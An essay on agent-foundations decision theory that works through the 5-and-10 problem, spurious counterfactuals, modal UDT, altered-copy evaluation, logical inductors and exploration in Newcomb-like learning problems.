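Chris Leong objects that an agent that can't prove what it will choose may still be able to prove something correlated with the choice. Suppose the agent pictures a number only just before choosing, and always pictures the number on the bill it is about to take. From a scan of its brain, we might prove that it will picture a five without proving anything about which bill it takes. Now suppose it takes the $10. Then it pictured a ten, which contradicts our proof that it pictured a five, and from this contradiction we can derive any value for the $10. The same problem arises if we can work out from a reliable predictor's machinery that it forecast the agent would take the $5.

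Slepnev's agent is better protected than the objection suggests. If PA proves that the agent pictures a five, and also that if it takes the $10 it pictures only a ten, then PA proves that the agent doesn't take the $10. If such a proof exists, even one that relies on mental pictures, the oracle reports it and the agent takes the $10. A sound theory therefore can't prove both premises.

An agent with a limited search is more vulnerable, because it may prove both premises and stop before combining them. But it would also have to combine them to derive an absurd value for the $10 from the contradiction. The programmer can therefore fix this problem by letting the search for a proof against an action run a little longer than the search for values.

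The objection is stronger against the onlooker. *Third-person counterfactuals* distinguishes an agent asking "what if I did this?" while deciding from someone else asking "what if it had done that?" about the agent. The chicken rule applies only to the agent's theory. An onlooker with the brain scan and a stronger theory can prove that the agent takes the $5, and she cannot use the rule to work out what would have happened if it had taken the $10.

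Leong's underlying objection is that the rule avoids one kind of contradiction but doesn't explain how to construct the situation in which the agent takes the other bill. A situation can be consistent and still be the wrong one to consider. The version of Slepnev's agent in provability logic has this problem.

### The agent as a formula

Provability logic is a small formal system for reasoning about the symbol □, "PA proves", with Löb's theorem as one of its axioms. *From halting oracles to modal logic*, a tutorial, explains how to turn an agent that consults an oracle into a formula of this logic. Suppose that the agent takes the $10 if PA proves that doing so yields 10, and otherwise takes the $5. Let T stand for "the agent takes the $10" and W for "the world returns 10". The two programs then become two equivalences:

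T ↔ □(T → W)

W ↔ T

Replacing W with T gives T ↔ □(T → T). "If T, then T" is provable, so T is true, and the agent takes the $10. This calculation replaces the imaginary oracle, and it works whenever the agent's formula mentions actions and outcomes only inside boxes. This requirement reflects the fact that the agent can only reason about the world, while the world program can run the agent.

This version of the agent is called modal UDT because provability logic is a modal logic. As Soares and Fallenstein describe it, the agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action that provably leads to one of them. If it finds no such action, it takes a default action.

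Modal UDT has no explicit chicken rule. But if PA proved that the agent doesn't take some action, PA would also prove that the action leads to the best outcome. The agent looks for proofs of that kind first, so it would take the action unless it had already found another that leads to the best outcome. If it had, the spurious conditional would be harmless, because the agent would get the best outcome anyway. In the calculation above, for example, PA proves that the agent takes the $10 and can therefore prove any value for the $5, but the agent has already chosen the $10. Slepnev's 2011 agent also takes the $10, but PA can't prove that it does.

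### A ten-dollar bill that may be worthless

Modal UDT can still take the wrong bill. Suppose taking the $5 bill always yields $5, and taking the $10 bill yields $10 unless PA proves that the agent doesn't take it, in which case it yields nothing. Suppose also that, for each outcome, the agent considers the $10 bill before the $5 bill.

Modal UDT takes the $5, even though any agent that takes the $10 gets $10. PA is sound, so if an agent takes the $10, PA doesn't prove that it doesn't, and the exception doesn't apply. A program that takes the $10 unconditionally therefore gets $10. As before, let T be "the agent takes the $10", and let C be the sentence "if T, then PA proves not-T".

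1. Suppose that PA proves C. Whenever PA proves not-T, taking the $10 yields nothing. So PA also proves "if T, the agent gets $0".
2. Suppose also that the agent takes the $10. PA proves from the world's code that taking the $5 yields $5, so the agent's search stops there at the latest. The agent can have taken the $10 only because PA proves that taking it yields $10, or that taking it yields $5.
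3. The agent can't get two different amounts. So either of those proofs, combined with "if T, the agent gets $0", gives a proof of not-T.
4. If PA proves C, then, it is true that if the agent takes the $10, PA proves that it doesn't. This is C itself.
5. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves "□C → C". By Löb's theorem, PA proves C.
6. As in step 1, PA therefore proves that taking the $10 yields nothing.

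If the agent took the $10, then by C there would be a proof that it doesn't, and PA would be unsound. So it takes the $5.

This mistake differs from the one in Demski and Garrabrant's program because here PA doesn't prove that the agent leaves the $10. The conditional "if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing" therefore isn't true merely because PA has ruled out its antecedent. PA can't prove its own consistency, so it leaves open situations in which it is inconsistent, and the agent takes the $10 only in those situations. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that the agent doesn't take the $10. That proof would make the agent take the $10, as if it were following the chicken rule, and would also make the bill worthless. So when the agent considers taking the $10, it considers only what would happen if such a proof had provoked it into doing so.

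One might call the problem unfair, because the payoff depends on what PA proves about the agent as well as on what the agent does. For any problem in which the payoff provably depends only on the action, some sound extension of PA is strong enough for modal UDT to find the best action. Even then, no single version of modal UDT succeeds on every problem, since one can always build a problem that punishes an agent for acting as that version does. But an agent punished in this way could not have helped itself by acting differently, whereas modal UDT would have gained here by taking the $10.

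The failure is also hard for the agent's designer to notice. When PA proves no value for some action, she knows that she can't rely on the agent's choice. Here PA proves exactly one value for each bill, and by those values the $5 is the better choice. *Third-person counterfactuals* notes that the optimality result for modal UDT tests instead whether another agent would have done better. This agent fails that test, since a program that always takes the $10 gets twice as much.

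### A bet on the consistency of arithmetic

*a counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* gives a simpler example of the same kind. Taking the $5 again yields $5. Taking the $10 yields $10 if PA is consistent, and nothing if it isn't. The agent takes the $10 if PA proves that doing so yields $10, and otherwise takes the $5. Since PA is consistent, the agent ought to take the $10. But PA proves that doing so yields nothing:

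1. Suppose that the agent takes the $10 and gets $10. Then PA is consistent.
2. By its code, the agent takes the $10 only if PA proves "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $10".
3. PA can verify that this proof exists, so it also proves that the agent takes the $10. It follows that PA proves that the agent gets $10, and hence that PA is consistent.
4. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA is therefore inconsistent, which contradicts step 1.
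5. So if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing.

The agent therefore takes the $5. If PA also proved that the $10 yields $10, the agent would take it, and by the same argument PA would be inconsistent. PA still can't prove that the agent leaves the $10, because PA can't prove its own consistency. If PA were inconsistent, the agent's search would succeed and the agent would take the $10.

The error is in step 2, the inference from the agent's action back to its cause. The inference is logically valid, but it shows only what must have been true for the agent to take the $10. The professor who considered slashing his own tires made the same mistake when he assumed that he must have had a good reason. A causal intervention would prevent this mistake, but nobody has a satisfactory way to apply one to a program whose action follows from its code.

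If conditionals about untaken actions depend on what the reasoner knows, an agent that reasons in PA would be justified in having no opinion about the $10, because it doesn't know that PA is consistent. We do know this, so we say that taking the $10 would have yielded $10. Modal UDT has no opinion in a related problem, where one action pays if PA is consistent and the other pays if it isn't. PA proves no value for either action, so the agent falls back on its default. But the agent's ignorance doesn't justify the definite answer that PA gives in the example with the bills, as if taking the $10 would *make* arithmetic inconsistent.

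Giving the agent a stronger theory solves only this version of the problem. An agent that reasons in PA with the added axiom "PA is consistent" can prove that taking the $10 bill yields $10, and takes it. But it fails in the same way if the bill's value depends on the consistency of the stronger theory.

Limiting the length of the agent's search doesn't help either. Garrabrant had conjectured that if "taking this action leads to this result" has a much shorter proof than "taking this action doesn't lead to this result", then the result is a real consequence of the action. If the agent searches only proofs up to some length, PA can prove, by following the agent's whole run, that the agent leaves the $10, and therefore also that taking the $10 yields $10. But that second proof must be longer than the agent's limit, or the agent would have found it and taken the $10. The proof that taking the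 $10 yields nothing is still short, so Garrabrant's test selects the wrong conditional.

### Weakening the logic instead

The chicken rule changes how the agent uses its theory without changing the theory itself. One could instead change the logic so that Löb's theorem no longer holds. Ahrenbach (2024) takes this approach in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* for agents with beliefs, whether or not those beliefs come from proofs.

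In logics of belief, □A means "the agent believes A". Most of these logics assume that the agent believes whatever the logic proves, believes what follows from its beliefs, and never believes a contradiction. They also assume positive introspection, which means that if the agent believes something, it believes that it believes it. If the agent can consider sentences about its own beliefs, Löb's theorem then holds for belief, and the assumptions contradict each other. The logic proves that the agent doesn't believe that 0 = 1, so the agent believes this too. It then has to believe that 0 = 1, just as PA would prove 0 = 1 if it proved its own consistency.

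Ahrenbach replaces positive introspection with two weaker conditions, each in its own logic. In one, if an agent believes something, its *beliefs* must be compatible with its knowing that thing. In the other, only what it *knows* must be compatible with this. Löb's proof then fails, because it uses the step from "S is provable" to "it is provable that S is provable", and positive introspection supplied the matching step for belief.

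Ahrenbach's change blocks one way an agent could end up taking the $5, though he doesn't discuss the 5-and-10 problem. An agent might correctly believe "if I believe that I will take the $5, I will take it". If Löb's theorem held for its beliefs, it would then have to believe that it will take the $5. In Ahrenbach's logics, it can accept the conditional and still have no opinion about which bill it will take.

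This is of little use to a program that searches for proofs in PA. If PA proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is provable. The programmer can't drop this fact of arithmetic as she might drop an assumption about belief. Ahrenbach's logics also keep the material conditional, so an agent that has concluded in any other way that it will take the $10 still believes every conditional that begins "if I take the $5". The agent that reasoned "I will never take $5" in Nesov's puzzle used no form of Löb's theorem, and these logics would not stop it.

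Ahrenbach's assumptions about knowledge also lead to a contradiction. He assumes that whatever the agent knows is true and that it knows everything the logic proves, and he insists that it must be able to consider sentences about itself. Take the sentence "the agent doesn't know this sentence". If the agent knew the sentence, it would be true, so the agent wouldn't know it. The agent therefore doesn't know the sentence, which makes it true. But this proof uses only the logic's own assumptions, so the agent does know the sentence. Philosophers call this the knower paradox, and it doesn't use positive introspection. Beliefs can be false, so the argument doesn't affect belief in the same way, and Ahrenbach's proposal is more convincing for belief than for knowledge.

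The chicken rule and Ahrenbach's logics limit an agent's self-knowledge in different ways. Slepnev's agent, which follows the chicken rule, can use everything that PA proves, but it can't prove which bill it will take. An agent with one of Ahrenbach's logics may believe that it will take the $10 before it does so, but it might not believe that it has this belief. It also can't use the theorem that lets two FairBots cooperate, and Ahrenbach leaves open whether such agents would cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

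## An agent that evaluates altered copies of itself

An agent can avoid spurious counterfactuals without limiting its self-knowledge. To evaluate taking the $5, it can work out the payoff in a world that contains a copy of the agent that simply takes the $5, instead of reasoning from the premise "I take the $5". Even an agent that is certain to take the $10 can do this, because the copy does take the $5.

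One online proposal builds such copies with a function called CounterfactuallyDoing. It starts from Demski and Garrabrant's two programs, but the world program now takes any agent program as input instead of calling one particular agent by name. It runs that agent and returns 5 or 10 to match the agent's choice. The agent program takes a reference to itself and a label for its situation as inputs.

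CounterfactuallyDoing takes an agent, a situation and an action, and returns a new agent. In that situation, the new agent returns the given action without deliberating. In any other situation, it runs the old agent's code, but gives that code a reference to the new agent, so that the code reasons about the altered program. With the two bills there is only one situation, and the agent proceeds as follows:

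1. It builds a copy that returns 5 and a copy that returns 10.
2. It searches for proofs of sentences of the form "the world returns x if it runs the copy that takes the $5, and y if it runs the copy that takes the $10", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
3. If it finds a proof of a sentence in which x is greater than y, it returns 5. Otherwise, it returns 10.

PA can prove in a few lines that x is 5 and y is 10, by following what the world program does with each copy. If PA is consistent, it proves no other values for x or y, so the search for a proof that favours the $5 fails and the agent takes the $10.

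### Why the spurious proof disappears

Demski and Garrabrant's program took the $5 because it proved a sentence that became true when it took the $5. The corresponding sentence here is "the world returns 5 if it runs the copy that takes the $5, and 0 if it runs the copy that takes the $10". A proof of this sentence would still make the agent take the $5, but taking the $5 wouldn't make the sentence true, because the other copy would still take the $10 and get $10. The step from "this sentence is provable" to "this sentence is true" therefore fails, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

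The agent's confidence in its own good judgment can't mislead it either. The copy that takes the $5 does so because its code contains the number 5, so its choice isn't evidence that $5 is the larger sum. Similarly, a copy of the professor that was built to slash his tires today needs no hidden reason to do it.

The agent can even know its choice in advance. Suppose it runs the world program on each copy, instead of searching for proofs, and takes the action of the copy that gets more. There is then a short proof in PA that the agent takes the $10. Such a proof would have let Slepnev's programs prove any value at all for taking the $5. It doesn't affect this agent, because the world program still returns 5 when it runs the copy that takes the $5.

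The method also extends to several choices. Suppose an agent first names a prize of $5 or $10 and later asks for one, and gets the prize only if the two match. To value naming the $10, it builds a copy that names the $10 and works out what that copy will ask for. The copy in turn considers two further copies. One names the $10 and asks for the $5, and gets nothing. The other names the $10 and asks for the $10, and gets it. So the copy asks for the $10, and naming the $10 is worth $10. The calculation ends because each new copy has one more choice settled. (This works if the agent runs its copies. If every copy searched for proofs, the agent might have to prove that a copy's search fails, which can take a very long proof.)

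*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* proposes a similar agent, which numbers its decisions. To evaluate an action at decision 12, it considers a copy of its original self, altered to take that action when it reaches decision 12. One reader replied that this solves the problem by restoring a barrier between the decision process and the rest of the world. Like Alexei with his video game, the agent again has a marked place for its input.

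### What a copy leaves out

A deterministic program cannot logically return anything other than its actual output, but a different program that always takes the $5 is possible. *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* therefore avoids impossible suppositions by pairing a different action with different code, an approach it calls "policy-dependent source code." Many different programs take the $5, so somebody has to choose which one to imagine. CounterfactuallyDoing picks a program that differs from the agent in a single situation. This can give the wrong answer if the world responds to anything besides the action, even though it seems the natural choice.

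Suppose somebody removes the $10 bill after one minute, and the agent needs two minutes to think. The copy that takes the $10 acts at once and gets $10. The agent therefore decides on the $10, which is gone by then, when it could still have had the $5. The programmer could make each copy wait as long as the agent does, but she would have to know that timing mattered. Soares and Fallenstein raise a related worry about causal decision theory, that an agent might overheat if some actions take more computation than others.

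### One call or two

A reader of the CounterfactuallyDoing proposal objected that it was basically causal decision theory, since it sets the action by hand just as a causal intervention does. With two bills this makes no difference. It does in Newcomb's problem, where Slepnev's world program calls the agent once to predict its choice and once to make the choice. The agent can put the copy in place of both calls or only the call that makes the choice:

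| | Copy replaces both calls | Copy replaces only the choice, and the agent was predicted to take one box | Copy replaces only the choice, and the agent was predicted to take both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy takes one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Copy takes both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If the altered copy replaces both the call used for the prediction and the call used for the choice, taking one box looks far better. If it replaces only the call used for the choice, taking both boxes looks $1,000 better whatever the prediction was. The agent then takes both, as the predictor foresaw, and gets $1,000.

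CounterfactuallyDoing can give either result. The agent takes one box if the world program runs its input for both the prediction and the choice, and both boxes if the program keeps a separate copy of the original agent for the prediction. The proposal's author answered the objection in similar terms, saying that the construction could be used with any decision theory and was only meant to get very simple decisions right. The objection is correct that this is an intervention, but whether it gives the causal answer depends on how the world program is written.

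*Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs* describes a causal agent that tries to run every part of the world program and treats any part that takes too long as an unknown quantity. A copy of the agent always takes too long, because it would have to simulate an agent that simulates an agent, and so on. The agent therefore treats the prediction as an unknown that doesn't depend on its choice, and takes both boxes.

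One reader asked which of two identical calls this agent would regard as itself. The reply was that if both calls are to the same function, even a causal agent knows that it controls both, and takes one box. To get the usual result, where a causal agent takes both boxes, the predictor must run a function with the same code but a different name. So renaming a function can change what a causal agent does, even though both functions compute the same number. A causal theorist could defend this by saying that the two names stand for separate events, and that the later one can't affect the earlier.

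Nesov thinks that marking the agent's place in the world program invites this kind of mistake. In one of his versions of Newcomb's problem, the world program receives the agent's action as an input and runs another program to produce the prediction. The input draws attention to the choice, though the prediction matters just as much. He calls this "explicit dependence bias". He proposes inserting the agent's code where the input was, forgetting that the place was ever marked, and working out from scratch everything that depends on the decision.

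### Drawing a graph or searching for proofs

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, compare two ways of working out what depends on an agent's decision. In their example, the agent plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the copy cooperates with probability p, a causal evaluation values cooperating at 2p and defecting at 2p + 1, so the agent defects. Soares and Fallenstein think it should cooperate, because both players are certain to do the same thing.

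One way to get this result is to draw a graph like those used in causal decision theory, but add a node for the agent's *algorithm*, with arrows to both players' actions. When the agent sets that node to "cooperate" and follows the arrows, it finds that both players cooperate. This amounts to replacing both calls in Newcomb's problem.

The hard part is drawing the graph, which has to show that two physical processes carry out the same algorithm even if one is written in another programming language or deliberately disguised. It also has to represent opponents that only partly match the agent. Suppose the opponent does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. Cooperating is then worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so the agent should still cooperate. To work this out, the agent needs a graph in which the opponent's action depends partly on the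 agent's algorithm and partly on chance. Nobody has a general rule for how far a change to one algorithm should carry over to another when the opponent relies on an imperfect model of the agent.

The other way is to search for proofs, as modal UDT does. Because the players provably do the same thing, the agent finds no proof that an action yields 3, so it cooperates, which provably yields 2. Nobody has to mark the agent's place in the world program, because any proof about the outcome must cover every copy. In the comments on *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, Slepnev admitted that when the calls to the agent are easy to find, his proof search adds "not much" to replacing each call with a constant.

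But these proofs use the material conditional, so they need something like the chicken rule to exclude spurious conditionals. Evaluating an altered copy doesn't require such a rule, but someone has to specify where to insert the copy. Soares and Fallenstein found neither method satisfactory and doubted that logical implication was the right way to reason about actions an agent doesn't take.

### How much of the world is the agent

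Suppose a predictor named Omicron can't foresee what you would draw if handed a pencil, but can foresee whether you will take one box. Omicron has no copy of you as a whole person. *Notes on can you control the past* argues that Omicron may still have run your decision procedure on this one simple problem, and that the procedure, rather than the person, controls what is in the box. On this view, the agent should replace every run of the procedure, including past runs.

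Schwarz gives a case in which this seems to go too far. A man is wondering whether to have children. He knows they would make his life miserable, but he values existing, even if he is miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and used the same decision theory, the one Yudkowsky and Soares defend. If that theory recommended having no children, his father would probably have had none, and he wouldn't exist. So he has children and is miserable, although he already exists and nothing he does now can change that. The case has the structure of Newcomb's problem, with his father's decision in place of the prediction.

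Schwarz also asks whether we may hold the procedure's answers to other problems fixed when we suppose that it returns something different in one. CounterfactuallyDoing changes what the program does in one situation and runs the old code in all the others. An answer in those other situations changes only if the old code reaches a different answer when it reasons about the altered program.

### An opponent who can tell the difference

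The author of CounterfactuallyDoing concedes that the construction can fail in a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the players can read each other's code. Suppose the opponent cooperates only if its cooperation is what makes the other player cooperate. The agent evaluates cooperating by imagining a copy that always cooperates. That copy would cooperate whatever the opponent did, so the opponent defects against it, and the copy gets 0. The copy that always defects gets 1. The agent therefore defects, and so does the opponent. (FairBot would cooperate with the copy that always cooperates, so the agent has no such difficulty in evaluating cooperation with FairBot.)

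The mistake is that the opponent reads different code when it faces the copy than when it faces the agent. An agent that cooperates only because the opponent's cooperation depends on it might have earned 2, but no altered copy cooperates for that reason. The author accepts this result, arguing that an agent should ignore the difference between reliably making a choice and having committed itself to the choice beforehand. If others have already read the agent's code, it is probably not making the choice in the moment anyway. That is a reasonable view of what the agent controls, but the agent earns 1 less here because the opponent does not ignore the difference.

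In causal decision theory, a similar distinction depends on timing. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that follows this theory and is about to play the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself. If the agent can rewrite its code before it is copied, it will make itself cooperate, because the copy will then cooperate too. If it can do so only after the copying, it will leave its code alone and defect.

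### Walking to the cliff edge

A similar question arises about people, even though they don't have source code to edit. In *Why would you do that?*, Schwarz considers someone who is afraid of heights and sensibly stays away from the edge of a cliff. To say what would have happened if she had walked to the edge, we have to decide whether she would still have been afraid.

Suppose her motives change to fit the act. She would have gone only if she weren't afraid, so we imagine her enjoying the view. If standing at the edge without fear is better than staying away with it, decision theory wrongly implies that she should go. The same problem arises with Schwarz's Professor Procrastinate, who declines to write a review because he knows he would never finish it. If we imagine that he accepted for good reasons, we may imagine a more dutiful man who does finish, and then decision theory implies that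 he ought to accept. Also, if an agent's motives always changed to fit her act, she would maximize expected utility whatever she did, as the money-optimizer assumed about itself.

*Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking* (Gallow, 2022) shows how easily people slip between the two ways of imagining an act. You are standing on a roof with no safety net below. I say that if you jumped, you would die. You answer that you have no death wish, so if you jumped, there would be a net. I hold fixed that there is no net, while you hold fixed that you want to live. Neither claim seems false, but only mine helps someone decide whether to jump.

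Suppose the woman at the cliff keeps the same motives. She is still afraid and has every reason to stay away, so a glitch in her brain must have made her go to the edge. She would probably turn round at once, wonder what was wrong with her, and see a doctor. Schwarz thinks these aren't the situations we have in mind when we ask how good it would be to go to the edge. Giving each kind of situation some probability only combines the two problems.

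Evaluating an altered copy amounts to holding the agent's motives fixed. If walking to the edge of the cliff takes several decisions, the copy takes the first step because it is programmed to. It then reverts to its old procedure and turns back, because it is still afraid of heights. The result therefore depends on whether we treat the walk as one decision or several. For Professor Procrastinate, this method gives the right answer, since a copy that accepts the review still fails to write it.

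The glitch looks strange partly because nothing leads up to it. *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* discusses Jonathan Bennett's example of a dam that bursts and sweeps away the cars on a road. If there had been no cars on the road, nobody would have died. We normally imagine this by supposing that the cars never entered the road. If we supposed instead that they vanished when the dam burst, there would also have been an inquiry into their disappearance. Starting the imagined difference earlier removes the inquiry, but in Newcomb's problem it may also change what the predictor saw.

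Dmitri, a commenter on Schwarz's post, suggested that we hold the woman's beliefs and desires fixed but also assume that she acts for some reason, even one that doesn't justify going. That reason keeps her going until she reaches the edge. Schwarz wondered what to say if she has no reason at all. She wouldn't turn round, because we have ruled that out, but she couldn't say why she was going if somebody asked. Either she would notice that she had made a bizarre mistake, or we would have to imagine that she had become unable to reflect on her choices. The copy that takes the $5 avoids this difficulty only because it stops as soon as it has returned 5.

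## A learning agent that must value actions it never takes

Proofs and altered copies both start from the world's code. An agent without that code, or without time to work out what follows from it, has to estimate what each action yields and correct its estimates from experience. But it only has experience of the actions it takes, so if it undervalues the $10 bill enough to leave it alone, it never corrects that estimate.

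Its estimates can go wrong in this way even if every conditional it believes is true. A commenter on *What a reduction of “could” could look like* gave the earlier example of an agent that acts on two true conditionals and gets 5 from action 2, when action 1 would have given it 1,000. The commenter had once thought one could judge a source of probabilities by how much probability it gives to false statements. The source in the example would score very well by that measure, but the agent using it would still get 995 less than it could have.

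The material conditional is again part of the problem. An agent that is 99% sure it won't take action 1 must be at least as sure of every material conditional that begins "if I take action 1". Conditional probability does distinguish between the possible outcomes of action 1. If the agent assigns a probability of 1% to taking action 1, and 0.9% to taking it and getting 1,000, then its probability of getting 1,000 given action 1 is 90%. But the agent could have divided that 1% differently among outcomes, and if it never takes action 1, no observation will favour one division over another.

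Someone replying in the thread doubted that anyone could prove such an estimator reliable without assuming far too much about how well it behaves. Researchers have since found an estimator with strong guarantees, but it has the same problem with actions the agent never takes.

### A market in mathematical statements

A logical inductor is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Garrabrant developed it with Benson-Tilsen, Critch, Soares and another colleague. It works like a market in which traders can buy contracts on each statement. A contract pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true, and its price is the statement's probability. Each trader is a program with its own betting strategy. As a theorem prover gradually settles statements, the market pays out on them.

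The inductor sets prices so that no efficiently computable trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Suppose that a tenth of the digits in some hard-to-compute sequence are 7s, but the market keeps charging 30 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the next digit is a 7. A trader could get richer without limit by selling these contracts, so the inductor must bring the price down towards 10 cents, even before anyone has computed the digits. This guarantee is about the long run, and *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task.

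A market like this can also price statements about an agent that uses it. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. In each round, it looks up the market's expected payoff conditional on taking each bill, then takes the bill with the higher expected payoff. We would expect the agent to learn to take the $10.

### Bets that the market calls off

The agent may not learn this. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) describes a logical inductor that leads the agent to take the $5 every time. One trader starts with most of the money in the market and spends it on conditional bets. If a bet's condition turns out to be false, the market cancels the bet and returns the stake.

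For example, the trader might pay 99 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the agent takes the $10 bill and gets nothing. The trader would lose its 99 cents if the agent took the $10 bill and got $10, but would get a refund if the agent took the $5 bill. The trader also bets, correctly, that taking the $5 bill yields $5.

These bets are large enough to keep the conditional value of the $10 bill near zero, so the agent takes the $5. The trader's bet on the $5 was accurate and the market calls off its bet on the $10, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same in the next round. A better-informed trader would take the other side of the bet on the $10, but the market would call off that bet too, so this trader never earns the money it would need to move the price.

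Garrabrant's argument shows that a logical inductor can mislead the agent in this way, but not that every logical inductor does. A reader asked whether a single dominant trader is representative. Someone replied that these markets are hard to analyze precisely, so researchers often look at the worst case, and that worst cases probably correspond to real problems in very capable agents.

The replies also include a remedy for this particular example. It is easy to prove that taking the $10 yields $10, so a market that follows ordinary logic and gives every proved statement a probability of 1 would value both bills correctly. But logical inductors are meant for problems in which the agent can't prove what its actions yield.

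The same reader suggested that the market should always give each action at least a small probability. This wouldn't make the misleading trader lose money, because the market calls off bets based on what the agent does, not on the probabilities it assigned. The trader can lose money only if the agent sometimes takes the $10.

### Trying the other bill

An agent explores if it sometimes takes an action that looks worse than another. Suppose it has a 1% chance in each round of taking the bill with the lower estimate. Over 1,000 rounds, it will take the $10 about ten times, and the chance that it never takes it is about 1 in 23,000. Garrabrant's misleading trader, which stakes all its money each round, loses its stake on the $10 the first time the agent takes that bill.

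The estimate recovers quickly in a simpler learner, which values the $10 bill at the average of a starting guess of $0 and every payoff it has received from that bill. After two tries, the estimate is $20 / 3, or about $6.67, which is already more than $5. After ten tries, it is about $9.09. Once the learner has switched to the $10 bill, it experiments with the $5 bill instead, which costs it an average of 5 cents a round.

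Garrabrant compares exploration to the chicken rule, but an agent that explores does take actions it thinks are bad, while a program with a sound theory never has to act on the chicken rule. Exploring loses little money when the choice is between two bills, but it could be disastrous elsewhere. For example, someone with a 1% chance each day of walking off a cliff would have about a 1 in 40 chance of surviving the year.

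### Experiments that mislead

An agent that explores can take the $10 because it looks better or because a random draw selected that action. Garrabrant warns that taking it for one reason can have different results from taking it for the other, especially if somebody is predicting the agent.

In his example, the agent keeps the bill it takes and also gets a much larger reward for being likely, in a predictor's opinion, to take the $5. The predictor has the same beliefs as the agent, so it knows how often the agent explores but not when. Let the extra reward be $100 times the predictor's probability that the agent takes the $5, and let the agent explore 1% of the time:

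| Bill the agent usually takes | Reward from the prediction | Total in an ordinary round | Total in an exploratory round |
|---|---|---|---|
| The $5 | $99 | $104 | $109 |
| The $10 | $1 | $11 | $6 |

Whichever bill the agent usually takes, it finds from its experiments that the $10 earns $5 more. It therefore learns to take the $10, and its average earnings fall from about $104 to about $11. The same thing happens in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate the agent. If the agent starts out cooperating, its random defections surprise the opponent and earn a high payoff, so the agent learns to defect, and the opponent then learns to expect defection.

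The random number works much like a causal intervention, because it cuts the link between the agent's action and the prediction. A predictor that could foresee each experiment would restore the link. In those experiments, taking the $5 would then earn the agent $105 and taking the $10 would earn only $10, so the agent could learn to take the $5.

An action's outcome can also depend on whether the agent takes it to explore. In the Troll Bridge problem, a troll destroys the bridge under anyone who crosses it as an experiment. An agent that has only crossed experimentally will conclude that crossing is fatal, and will never cross on purpose.

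*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an autonomous car that drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others, at random. Other drivers don't know which style it is using, so they treat it the same way every day. Comparing the two styles might favour careful driving, because the drop in accidents outweighs the longer journeys. But if cars of this type always drove carefully, other drivers would learn to cut them off, and careful driving would lose some of its advantage.

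### Where a learner can settle

Bell and colleagues study learners that estimate the value of each action and increasingly take the action with the highest estimate. A learner's policy is the set of probabilities with which it takes its actions. In their environments, the reward can depend on the policy as well as on the action.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 5, and the opaque box holds 10 with a probability equal to the learner's own probability of taking one box:

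| Probability of taking one box | Average reward when it takes one box | Average reward when it takes both | Average reward of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The best policy is to take one box every time. But under every policy in the table, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one. A learner that keeps trying both actions will discover this and move towards taking both, which earns half as much as the best policy.

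Bell and colleagues prove that a learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy, meaning one whose actions still have the highest expected utility once that policy is in place. The theorem assumes that the learner's estimates become accurate for the policy it settles on, and that it ends up taking only the actions with the highest estimates. If some other action were better under that policy, its estimate would eventually overtake the rest, and the learner would change its policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes, so the learner can't settle on the optimal policy.

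Without continued exploration, the theorem requires only that the actions the learner keeps taking are equally good. A learner that always takes one box can therefore go on doing so, and never find out that taking both would have paid 15 under its present policy. Here the learner keeps getting the larger sum because it doesn't know the value of the action it never takes, whereas in the example with the two bills, the same ignorance left the agent with the smaller sum.

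A policy can also be ratifiable but poor. Suppose a learner plays against an opponent that follows the same policy, and each gets 2 if both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b*, and nothing if they differ. Once the learner always chooses *b*, so does its opponent, which makes *b* the better choice. The learner's estimates are accurate, but a policy of always choosing *a* would have earned it twice as much.

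Some learners never settle. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to go to each city half the time, which is also the best policy. A learner that takes its favourite action except for rare experiments can't follow this policy, because it always has a favourite. A learner whose probabilities change smoothly with its estimates may do better. Bell and colleagues tested one on a version of the problem in which going to Aleppo gives a reward of 5 even when Death is there. It reliably learned the best policy, going to Aleppo two thirds of the time, as long as it reduced its randomness slowly enough. But they also constructed a problem in which such a learner moves away from the only ratifiable policy whenever it gets close.

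### Choosing a policy instead of an action

These learners evaluate individual actions, but the environment responds to the whole policy. Bell and colleagues suggest that learning the value of each policy would in principle avoid this problem, though they don't know how practical that would be.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a small learner that evaluates policies. It can treat several hypotheses as possible without giving them relative probabilities, and it picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those hypotheses. The paper reports that the learner finds the optimal policy in Newcomb's problem. The program is a proof of concept and handles only problems in which one round doesn't change the situation in the next.

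But an agent that prepares for the worst case has little reason to try an action it knows nothing about. Suppose the agent knows that the $5 bill is good but not whether the $10 bill is a worthless fake. Taking the $5 for ten rounds earns $50. Trying the $10 once and then taking whichever bill turned out better earns only $45 in the worst case, so an agent that follows only this rule never tries the $10.

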